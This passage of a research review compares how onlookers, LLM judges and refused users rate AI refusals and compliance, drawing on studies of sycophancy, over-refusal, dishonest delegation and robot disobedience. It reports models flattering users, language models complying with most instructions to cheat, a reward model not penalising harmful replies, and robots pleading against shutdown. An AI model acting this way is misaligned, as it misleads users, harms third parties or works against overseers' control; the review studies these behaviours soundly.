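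An LLM judge, like a reader, sees only the text, but two language models are not a sample of human readers. Each has leanings from its own training, which can affect all 50,000 comparisons. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven LLM judges with Arena's human voters and found systematic differences in how they responded to length, creativity and bold text. Human readers might share the LLM judges' leniency towards ethical refusals, or they might agree with the users.

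We found no study from 2025 or 2026 comparing human readers' ratings of refusals with ratings from the real users who were refused. The nearest is *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), in which three people and GPT-5.1 judged whether models had refused without good reason. The human annotators put the rate of unwarranted refusals at 21.5%, 15.0% and 10.0% for three training methods, and GPT-5.1 put it at 19.5%, 14.5% and 9.0%. Human readers and an LLM judge can evidently reach similar rates, at least when both have the same written definition of an unwarranted refusal. The study reports no ratings from anyone who made the requests.

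### How well do human outsiders do on other material?

Readers and users agree fairly well on which of two ordinary answers is better. To check the quality of its votes, *Chatbot Arena* had graduate students judge a sample of comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and looking facts up. The students agreed with the original users 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between these rates to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If so, the students were often right when they disagreed with the user.

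In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. People submitted a task, compared how two agents handled it, and voted. New participants then judged the same recordings for 25 of the tasks. Their majority verdict matched the original vote 63% of the time, and 100% of the time once the researchers removed ties. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people mostly rank the agents alike but differ in how large a gap they need to see before naming a winner. However, the 100% figure is based on very few tasks, and a larger sample would surely include some real reversals.

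Outsiders do much worse when they have to judge another person's thoughts or feelings. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 US social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and labelled each with emotions from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the post's author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

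The researchers scored the labels with F1, which is 1 when an outsider names exactly the emotions the author chose and falls when the outsider misses some or adds others. Language models scored 0.40, strangers similar to the author 0.32, and dissimilar strangers 0.28. Demographic similarity helped a little, but similar strangers' scores were still much closer to those of dissimilar strangers than to 1. Telling the language models the author's age group, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

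When the researchers merged the emotions into seven broad categories, the scores rose only to 0.54, 0.47 and 0.45, so outsiders weren't just confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

The authors' own labels have limits too. Every post was at least a day old, and some were nearly a year old, so the authors were partly judging their posts as readers. Two of the researchers also judged that 9% of the posts had labels that didn't reasonably fit the content. They kept those posts because nobody else can check what an author felt.

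Satisfaction with a conversation is also partly private. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, tested how consistently strangers rate it. Crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated each on 18 qualities while trying to adopt the viewpoint of the person looking for a film. Each conversation had about five raters on average.

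Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. When five raters' scores were averaged, reliability was 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.67 for usefulness, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness (how human the recommender seemed). For a single rater, it was at most 0.30. Ratings of many qualities also rose and fell together, so raters may have been scoring one overall impression instead of judging each quality separately.

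Müller and colleagues didn't compare these scores with ratings from the people in the conversations. A reliability of 0.69 means that another five strangers would probably rate the conversations similarly, but the person looking for a film could still have been bored throughout.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Suppose again that the nurse rates the refusal she received 2 out of 7 and a reader rates it 5. The reader may be missing information, he may have a different standard for a good refusal, or one of them may have rated carelessly. These causes call for different remedies, and a researcher can test for each.

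If readers and users disagree because the reader lacks information, supplying it should close the gap. One author in the emotions study posted a short introduction to a pet dove and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have guessed from the text. The nurse's reader doesn't know whether she is a nurse. If a researcher confirms that she is and his rating drops to 2, missing information caused the gap. The researcher has to choose the right information, though, because knowing an author's age, gender and race hardly helps a reader judge how the author feels about a dove.

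If the reader has a different standard from the nurse, he will still give the refusal a 5 after he learns everything she knows. He may think that a chatbot should never give out lethal doses, even to nurses. The people in *BrowserArena* who needed a bigger difference before they would name a winner also had a different standard.

Standards can change within the same person, too. Arena voters can pick a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters the researchers could follow over time. The voters' choice of winner showed no such trend in 2024. So if readers rate a user's conversation a year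 after the user did, some of the disagreement may come from a change in standards over that year. Asking both groups to compare two responses should reduce this problem, since comparisons drifted much less than verdicts on quality.

Random error shrinks when researchers average over more raters. In the film study, going from one rater to about five raised the reliability of satisfaction ratings from 0.30 to 0.69. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of missing information or different standards, because those shift many readers' ratings in the same direction.

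The gap between the LLM judges and the Arena users appeared across 2,655 ethical refusals, so random error can't explain it. The remaining explanations are differences in information and in standards. The users knew why they had asked, while the LLM judges had only the prompt, but the judges' ratings may also have given more weight to caution. Pasch couldn't separate these explanations by giving the judges each user's motive, because Arena doesn't record motives.

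### Why agreement among readers isn't enough

Researchers often defend their ratings by showing that the raters agreed with one another. High agreement rules out a lot of random error, but it can't show that the raters agree with the user.

Raw agreement can mislead even about the raters. In the emotions study, all the human raters of a post gave the same verdict on relief 78% of the time, yet relief was one of the emotions on which they matched the authors worst. Most posts express no relief, so raters can agree simply by leaving the box empty. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement:

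κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the emotions study, kappa between the outsiders' majority label and the author's label ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

Kappa doesn't correct for a bias that the raters share. Suppose two readers judge 100 refusals, each approves of 80, and they give the same verdict on 92. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. Suppose the users who received these refusals approved of only 30, all of them among the 80 that the first reader approved. That reader and the users agree on 50 cases, the 30 that both approved and the 20 that both rejected. Chance agreement is 0.38, so kappa is 0.12/0.62, or about 0.19. The readers agree well with each other but poorly with the users, which can't be seen from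 the first kappa alone.

More readers with the same leaning would only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows this with LLM judges on Arena comparisons. The researchers took the average verdict of three judges, each with five versions of the instructions, as the correct figure, then estimated it using one judge and one version. Their 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the correct figure 95% of the time, did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around that judge's biased estimate.

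Agreement between people and an LLM judge needs the same caution. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. They agreed with each other 47% of the time (kappa 0.19) and with the LLM judges 59% of the time (kappa 0.34). The higher figure is not necessarily strong support for the LLM judges, because a consistent judge can agree with inconsistent people more often than they agree with each other. Both figures also compare guesses with other guesses about what the user would prefer.

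In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 90% to 95% of the time about whether the model had refused. Their disagreements included cases of partial compliance. This makes "refusal" a fairly dependable label, but people who agree that a model refused may still disagree about whether it should have.

Comparing readers with users would fill part of this gap, but a user's rating isn't a correct answer to score readers against, as an author's emotion label nearly is. The nurse is the best judge of whether the refusal helped her, but not of how the chatbot should treat everyone who sends the same message. A reader who disagrees with her about how it should treat them may still have read the conversation correctly.

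## How do people react when an AI does what they ask?

In training, a refusal competes with an answer, so how people judge answers affects how often a model refuses. If they overrate answers that harm them or someone else, a model trained on their ratings will refuse too rarely. There is some evidence that they do. People rate an AI higher when it takes their side, even when it leaves them less willing to apologise, and some users regret following an AI's advice. But most of this research is about advice and agreement, and people who want an AI to do something harmful may react differently. The main exception is a set of experiments on cheating for small sums of money.

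### When an AI takes the user's side

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and then tested its effects on people. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but 11 language models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also responded to statements about questionable plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and endorsed the plan in 47% of the responses that took a clear position.

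Three experiments followed. In the first, 804 people each read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. They then read one AI reply, which said they were either in the right or in the wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 801 people, half of whom were told that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

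The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI or adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

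Affirmation also changed what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

People didn't seem to notice that the affirming AI was biased. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants called the affirming and critical models objective or fair about equally often. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it swayed them just as much. So a developer can't find sycophantic answers just by asking users whether an answer was fair.

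A model trained on these quality ratings would learn to side with its users. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too sycophantic.

But the live experiment doesn't show that people simply prefer flattery to good advice, because nobody checked who had been in the right in the participants' own conflicts, and the critical chatbot was told to condemn everyone. Someone who had done nothing wrong would have good reason to give it a low score. The 0.46-point difference in quality ratings therefore combines a liking for affirmation with some fair complaints about bad advice. This is less of a problem in the experiments with imagined conflicts, because the forum had judged those posters to be in the wrong.

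Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They compared only affirmation and criticism, so we can't tell how much of each effect came from one and how much from the other.

### Imagined conflicts and real ones

The role-players imagined a dispute, while the recipients discussed their own. Affirmation shifted both groups in the same direction. This isn't surprising, since anyone can imagine enjoying being told they were right, and an outside opinion in your favour is a reason to feel more confident whether the dispute is real or imagined.

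The effect was smaller in the live experiment than in the first imagined one. Affirmation moved people's sense of being right half as much, and their willingness to make amends little more than a third as much. One likely reason is that role-players know only a few paragraphs about the dispute and so rely heavily on the AI's reply, while people who lived through the conflict remember it and have probably already made up their minds.

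The averages behind these effects show a more complicated pattern. Cheng and colleagues report each difference as a percentage of the average after a critical reply, which is enough to work out approximate averages for the first experiment and the live one:

| | Imagined, critical reply | Imagined, affirming reply | Own conflict, critical AI | Own conflict, affirming AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
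| Willingness to make amends | 5.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Both groups felt about equally in the right after affirmation, but not after criticism, which role-players seem to have accepted more readily than people whose own behaviour the AI was criticising. The groups were about equally willing to apologise after criticism, but affirmation reduced role-players' willingness much more than the other group's. Perhaps people with a real friend to lose will apologise even when they think they were right, whereas role-players have no friendship at stake.

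These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differed in too many ways to give a clean estimate of the exposure gap:

- **The conflicts.** The researchers chose the imagined disputes because the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. For the live experiment they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, so those participants may have had less to apologise for.
- **The conversation.** Role-players read one prepared reply. The others had eight rounds in which to argue back, and told the story in their own words.
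- **The participants.** The live experiment excluded 881 of the 1,713 people who signed up because they couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of the researchers' examples.

Longer conversations might produce larger effects in the live experiment because they give an AI more chances to persuade, but they also give the user more chances to resist.

The effect on feeling right varied even between the two experiments in which participants imagined the situation. It was 2.07 in one and 1.55 in the other, although both used the same four disputes and some of the same replies. The live effect is smaller than the first figure by a half, but smaller than the second by only a third. A better test would give transcripts of the live conversations to new participants and ask them to imagine being the user, so that both groups judged the same conflict and the same replies.

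The ratings of the AI differed much less between the imagined and live experiments. The effect on quality ratings was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) in the first imagined experiment and 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) in the live one. These intervals overlap, so there may be no real difference. Quality ratings are also closest to what developers collect for training. On this evidence, role-players would be a reasonable substitute for real users in testing whether people reward agreement, but a poor one in measuring how much the agreement changes them.

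### Disagreeing is not refusing

The critical chatbot discussed people's conflicts for eight rounds without refusing, but told them they had behaved badly. They rated its quality about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than that of the chatbot that took their side. In the role-playing experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even refusals that gave a reason scored about 2.7 points below full answers for satisfaction, also on a seven-point scale. The comparison is rough because the requests and questions were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people mind disagreement much less than being refused.

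This gives developers another option for many requests. If a man asks a chatbot to confirm that he was right to read his partner's messages, it can tell him that he was wrong. A sycophantic answer is dangerous because he might believe it, and an honest answer removes that danger without refusing his request.

Giving the answer while expressing disapproval doesn't work when a nurse asks for a lethal dose. The number itself is dangerous, so a chatbot that supplies it creates the same risk with or without the disapproval. This is the main reason to be careful about applying research on sycophancy to refusals. That research shows that people reward an AI for endorsing them, but it doesn't measure how they would rate an AI that had carried out a harmful request.

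### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found that some users had acted on what the AI told them. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe risks were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorting a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for making moral judgments on the user's behalf, and 1 in 6,000 for taking over the user's personal decisions and actions. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in some areas, at about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

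Users rated 563,612 other conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Risky conversations had a higher share of positive ratings than this baseline for all three kinds of risk. But Sharma and colleagues found that when something in the conversation suggested that the harm had already happened, the share fell well below the baseline for moral judgments and actions, though it stayed above it for beliefs.

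We can't conclude from these ratings that people rate an AI's advice lower once they learn its consequences, because the researchers could identify these cases only from what users wrote. The signs of a harmful action included remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write such things are likely to click thumbs down. The group leaves out anyone who sent an AI-drafted message and was delighted with the result, and anyone who regretted the message but never came back to say so.

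The same problem affects the cases about beliefs, but in the opposite direction. One sign that a user had adopted a false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who make such remarks tend to give a thumbs up.

The data show that some people come to regret a kind of help that users usually rate highly, but not how often. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed up with the same people and found that GPT-4o's personal advice brought no lasting benefit to their well-being, but this result is not a second rating of the advice.

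A delayed rating corrects an earlier one only if the user has since found out that something went wrong. In the cases about beliefs, some users lost money or damaged relationships after Claude had supported their conspiracy theories, and most of them went on believing the theories. If asked again a month later, they might give another thumbs up.

The above-baseline ratings call for caution for two other reasons. People choose whether to leave feedback, and they may do it mostly when an answer is unusually good or bad. Also, positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025 while risky conversations became more common, so a risky conversation was more likely to come from a month when ratings were high in general. Sharma and colleagues compared risky conversations with a single baseline for the whole period, so this could account for a few points of the difference.

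The study provides little evidence about requests for help hurting other people, because Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent. They did this because they think an AI shouldn't empower such users. The results therefore concern people who may have harmed themselves or their relationships by trusting Claude too much.

### Does a reward model share users' preferences?

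If users reward risky answers, a reward model trained on human judgments might too. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited harmful compliance, such as a request to make a personal decision for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to produce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 labelled the replies that took over the user's judgment or supported a false belief.

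A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of harmful replies among the winners hardly changed as the sets grew. It would have risen if the model had favoured harmful replies and fallen if it had penalised them. The reward model therefore lacked the strong preference for harmful replies that the thumbs-up data might suggest, but training on its scores wouldn't have removed the behaviour either.

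Some of the labels are debatable, though. In one example, a tired user with a report due says they still haven't eaten and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14, although the first was labelled as harmful.

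The first reply seems reasonable, since the user wanted someone else to make a small decision and got a sensible one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes labelled identical advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase like "but you know best". They also counted explicit refusals as a good outcome. Training a chatbot to do well on this test could lead it to hand back decisions people had good reason to delegate, which many users would experience as another form of over-refusal.

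### When the request is dishonest

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to the kind of request that an AI might refuse. In the basic task, participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent for each point. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, and someone who always claimed a six would make 60.

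When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, and about 50% were honest when they chose examples for it to learn from. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial let people benefit from cheating without asking for it.

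A refusal policy that covered only explicit requests to lie would miss most of the people who used the dial. But if a machine refused to maximise profit, many of them could tell themselves that they had asked for nothing wrong and feel unfairly accused. They would then give the refusal low ratings, even though they had expected to gain from cheating.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. The researchers gave these to four language models and to 975 other people, who earned more if they followed the instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a second task, which involved reporting income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied less often, but compliance was still their most common response. Across both tasks, the models followed roughly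 60% to 95% of fully dishonest instructions. The people given the same kind of instructions followed roughly 25% to 40%, so they usually refused even though refusing cost them money. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Köbis and colleagues then tried adding three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting this particular result was dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the model's background instructions or after the user's. The ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions, where it reduced the odds of cheating by more than 99% in the dice task and by 94% in the tax task. The task-specific reminder had no detectable effect on the tax task when it was in the background instructions. A developer can't easily rely on the most effective method, because it requires a separate ban for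 each form of dishonesty.

The main experiments didn't ask people to rate a machine that had cheated for them against one that had refused. After trying the task themselves and delegating it to both people and machines, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves next time. The tasks were short and easy, so people may have seen little point in delegating them, and their preference isn't clear evidence that they disapproved of compliant machines.

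A supplementary study indicates more clearly what people wanted. Participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues' role-players gave full answers high ratings when pretending to have harmful aims, but the participants choosing agents stood to gain real money, if only a few cents. If developers trained a model on such choices, it would learn to cheat.

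The people who lose from the cheating have no say in these choices. In the tax experiment, participants rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 out of 7, and some still had an agent under-report their income at the charity's expense. A later rating from the same participants wouldn't necessarily correct for this, because the cheating had cost them nothing.

If the chatbot answers the nurse's question about the lethal dose, the nurse may give the answer a thumbs up, and so may someone in despair who sent the same words. Ratings collected a month later may leave out even the user who came to harm, because that person may have died.

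## What do studies of robots that refuse show?

People who watch or read about a robot refusing a wrong or dangerous order mostly approve. People who give the order themselves feel uncomfortable when the robot objects, and many of them back down. But the studies used different robots, orders and questions, and none of those below showed the same refusal to both onlookers and the person refused. In some robotics experiments, a machine objected to people's own orders and researchers recorded what those people did next. Chatbot research mostly lacks experiments of this kind.

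### Watching a robot turn someone down

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested how firmly a robot should reject an improper request. In the study, 58 people in the US watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win (the mild request) or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet (the serious request).

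The robot replies either with a gentle question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant watched all four combinations and rated each on scales from 0 to 100. On the harshness scale, 50 meant the reply was about right.

| | Gentle question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint** | About right; no clear change in how much people liked the robot | Much too harsh; people liked the robot less |
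| **Wallet** | Slightly too mild; no clear change in liking | About right; no clear change in liking |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the harshness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the offence. They describe harshness as face threat, meaning damage to a person's public self-image. There is overwhelming evidence that viewers found the rebuke too harsh for a hint, but weak evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. The data are only about 2.7 times as likely if the question was too mild as if it was about right.

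The likeability ratings don't clearly support matching either. If people like a robot for matching its tone to the offence, the rebuke should have been rated relatively better in the wallet case. But the analysis slightly favoured a simpler model, in which the reply's effect on likeability didn't depend on the request. Jackson and colleagues advise designers to choose the gentler reply when in doubt.

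The gentle question is also barely a refusal, because the robot might still look in the wallet if the student says yes. Viewers who found it too mild may have wanted a clearer "no" rather than a harsher one.

Nobody asked the student, who was playing a part in a video, what they thought of the reply. Viewers who find the gentle reply too mild are in effect saying that the student deserved more of a telling-off, which few people would say about themselves. Matching the reply to the offence also depends on judging correctly how serious the offence is. The viewers knew whose wallet it was, but a chatbot can't confirm that the nurse is really a nurse. If it were trained on viewers' judgments to be sternest about the most serious requests, it would be stern with her whenever it wrongly guessed that she wasn't one.

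Viewers also seem to want a robot to give moral reasons. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied orders that were wrong and difficult for the robot, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at someone. Participants watched videos and chose the reply they preferred. Their choices suggest that a robot should consistently say the order is wrong, but that it should mention its physical limits only in some situations.

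On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users who received refusals preferred technical ones to ethical ones. Onlookers may like moral reasons more than recipients do, but the requests were also very different. Throwing hot coffee at a person is clearly wrong, and a robot that says only that its arms are too weak implies that it would otherwise have done it. Most of the Arena prompts that drew ethical refusals weren't flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool.

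### Reading about a robot that prevents a mistake

A robot may also refuse because the person giving the order has overlooked something. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) call refusals "constructive disobedience" when they serve a higher rule or the person's underlying intention. They recruited 60 volunteers from two US naval warfare centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed the attention checks.

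The participants read about a remote worker who was testing two warehouse robots. Both robots put a first pallet where the worker asked. The worker then told each robot to put another pallet in a spot in front of an emergency exit. One robot did it, and the other declined, explaining that this would violate safety regulations.

Readers trusted the refusing robot more than the obedient one, rating its trustworthiness at 3.75 versus 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 5. They were also more willing to rely on it, with average ratings of 4.38 versus 2.86 on a seven-point scale.

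They saw less difference in the robots' reliability (0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5), and they rated the refusing robot 0.76 points lower for predictability on an 11-point scale. Briggs and Wasylyshyn see this as a real drawback of disobedience, partly because their earlier study found the same thing. In this study alone, the answers varied so widely that the difference in predictability could easily be due to chance.

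These readers could easily tell that the robot was right, because the story told them the pallet would block an exit. The worker it refused lost nothing, because the request was only a test. The nurse's position is almost the reverse, because she knows better than the chatbot why she wants the figure, and she has a patient waiting.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn didn't test mistaken refusals. They warn that the trust they measured may be on a "precarious peak", and that people could lose it if a robot overlooked hazards or refused without good reason. They also cite Malle and Phillips (2023), who found that trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched the rater's own moral view. If the same is true here, the ratings mostly show that readers agreed with this particular refusal, not that people like robots that refuse.

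### Giving the order in person

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014), students at Tufts University gave orders to Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each student entered a room where Nao was placing the last can on a red tower. The robot raised its arms in triumph and said that it had built the tower itself and was very proud of it. The student then had to order it to knock down at least one of three towers of cans, and was told that more was better.

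For ten students, the robot obeyed every order without complaint, and all ten had it knock down the red tower. For another ten, it protested when told to knock that tower down. After the first order, it said that it had just built the tower, and after the second, that it had worked really hard on it. After the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt and made a sobbing noise. If the student gave the order a fourth time, the robot walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over. Six of these ten students had it knock the tower down.

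So the robot delayed but eventually obeyed any student who kept insisting. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to an objection they can override. A chatbot user who is refused can rephrase the request, but can't count on the chatbot complying on the fourth attempt.

The difference between ten out of ten and six out of ten is weak evidence by itself. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.043, but they used a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.087.

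Two follow-up experiments make the effect more convincing. In the first, 13 more students met the protesting robot, and eight spared the red tower (the paper's discussion implies seven). In the second, a different robot protested on the builder's behalf to another 14 students, and seven spared the tower. Across all three experiments, 19 of the 37 students who heard a protest spared the tower, compared with none of the ten who didn't hear one.

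In the first experiment, students also rated the robot and the experience on nine-point scales:

| | Robot obeyed | Robot protested |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort in ordering it to knock down the red tower | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Robot was cooperative | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Robot's level of comprehension | 4.1 | 7.9 |

The protest made students less comfortable and made the robot seem less cooperative, but it also made the robot seem to understand much more. A developer who collected only comfort ratings would conclude that the protest was a mistake, even though ratings of the robot's understanding would support the opposite conclusion.

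The ratings were also a poor guide to what people did. Students who toppled the red tower after a protest did not report significantly more or less discomfort than those who spared it. In the two follow-ups combined, those who toppled it rated the robot more annoying (3.4 compared with 1.6) and less cooperative. Annoyance may have made them insist, but students who insisted also heard more protests, which may have caused the annoyance. The same could happen with chatbot ratings, since users who keep retrying a refused request get more refusals than users who give up.

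Some students tried to bargain, for example by offering to help rebuild the tower. In the questionnaire afterwards, three of those who had toppled the tower in the different-robot experiment expressed regret. One wrote that toppling it had made the robot cry.

The robot appealed to the students' sympathy without citing a rule or mentioning anyone who would be hurt, and the students gave up almost nothing by sparing the tower. So those who backed down didn't necessarily think the robot was right. Briggs and Scheutz warn that robots could use such displays to steer people in harmful ways, and that the displays can cause distress. Similarly, if a developer rewarded a chatbot whenever users dropped a refused request, the chatbot might learn to make them feel guilty.

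Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, found a similar effect in a laboratory study of 85 people, who could choose to switch a robot off after interacting with it. They were more likely to leave it on if it objected. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, 13 of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot said nothing. This robot couldn't refuse anything either, so this study also measures how effective a machine's pleading is.

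*Rebellion and Obedience* (2019) comes closer to what it's like when a machine blocks a task. It describes a handheld robot that could get in its user's way without speaking. The robot predicted which piece the user wanted to place next. In one mode it helped, and in another it deliberately went for a different piece, so the user had to correct their movement. Users reported more frustration when the robot worked against them. Their frustration ratings were also more sensitive to the robot's behaviour than their ratings of workload or performance.

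*Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) uses this frustration as a source of information. If the robot avoids the place where it predicts the user wants to put a tile and the user gets frustrated, the prediction was probably correct. An onlooker can't provide this information as directly, because only the user knows where they wanted the tile to go. A developer could likewise infer from the nurse's frustration that the chatbot had withheld what she wanted, but not whether it should have.

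The ratings from Jackson and colleagues' viewers and from the Tufts students can't show how far onlookers and recipients differ, because the viewers judged a moral rebuke aimed at a stranger, while the students heard a robot plead with them. Researchers could test the difference directly and fairly easily by filming the sessions with the tower, showing the recordings to new participants and asking them the same questions, but none of these studies did that.

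### Does the point of view change the ratings?

Three studies of robots did compare points of view directly, but none involved refusals. They help separate role (whose encounter it is) from exposure (whether the rater experiences it firsthand).

Chan, Hauser and Modak (2025), in *Shaping Perceptions of Robots With Video Vantages*, used videos of robots moving along hallways and signalling with their gaze. The camera showed the view of either a person meeting the robot or an observer. Participants consistently rated the robot as more socially intelligent when they saw the observer's view.

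Everyone watched a video, so exposure can't explain the difference. Viewers may have judged the robot more strictly when they imagined meeting it. But the two cameras also showed different things, and an observer might see more easily how a robot adjusts its path around someone. Only the effect of imagining the encounter would carry over to a chatbot refusal, because the reader and the nurse see the same text.

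Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, used virtual reality to show 24 people a robot passing through a group of pedestrians. Participants saw its path from overhead, through the eyes of the pedestrian closest to it (0.95 metres away), and through the eyes of the one furthest from it (about 2.5 metres away). They rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot was on seven-point scales. These are the averages across the three kinds of robot behaviour in the study:

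| | Sociability | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Distant pedestrian | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Closest pedestrian | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The close-up view was significantly more disturbing than the overhead view, though still not very disturbing. The difference in sociability between the two views could be due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on overhead views to judge how people will feel about a robot that passes them.

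The distant pedestrian's view also put participants inside the scene, but it was rated no more disturbing than the view from above. Being in the scene seems to have mattered less than being the person the robot nearly brushed past. If refusals worked the same way, a colleague watching over the nurse's shoulder would rate the refusal much as a reader does, and most of the gap between the reader's and the nurse's ratings would come from being the person refused. This is only an analogy, since a robot passing within a metre may seem physically threatening in a way that text on a screen doesn't.

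Agrawal and colleagues also had the robot slow down and nod at the participant. Close up, this raised sociability from 3.50 to 4.48 but didn't significantly change how disturbing the robot was. From overhead, sociability was 3.99 with or without the nod. People who judge from outside may therefore undervalue a courtesy aimed at the person in the encounter. The courtesy may also improve that person's impression of the machine without making the encounter less unpleasant, and a polite refusal could have the same limits.

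Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *VID2REAL HRI*, tested whether ratings of a robot from video match ratings made in person. A four-legged robot needed a passer-by to open a door for it. In one version it stopped and waited in silence, and in another it looked at the person and asked for help. A total of 385 people watched first-person videos of these and two intermediate versions, imagining that they were the passer-by. Another 26 people met the robot at the same door, where half saw the silent version and half saw the version that looked and asked.

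| | Silent robot | Robot that looked and asked |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence out of 5, online | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Social intelligence out of 5, in person | 3.43 | 3.95 |
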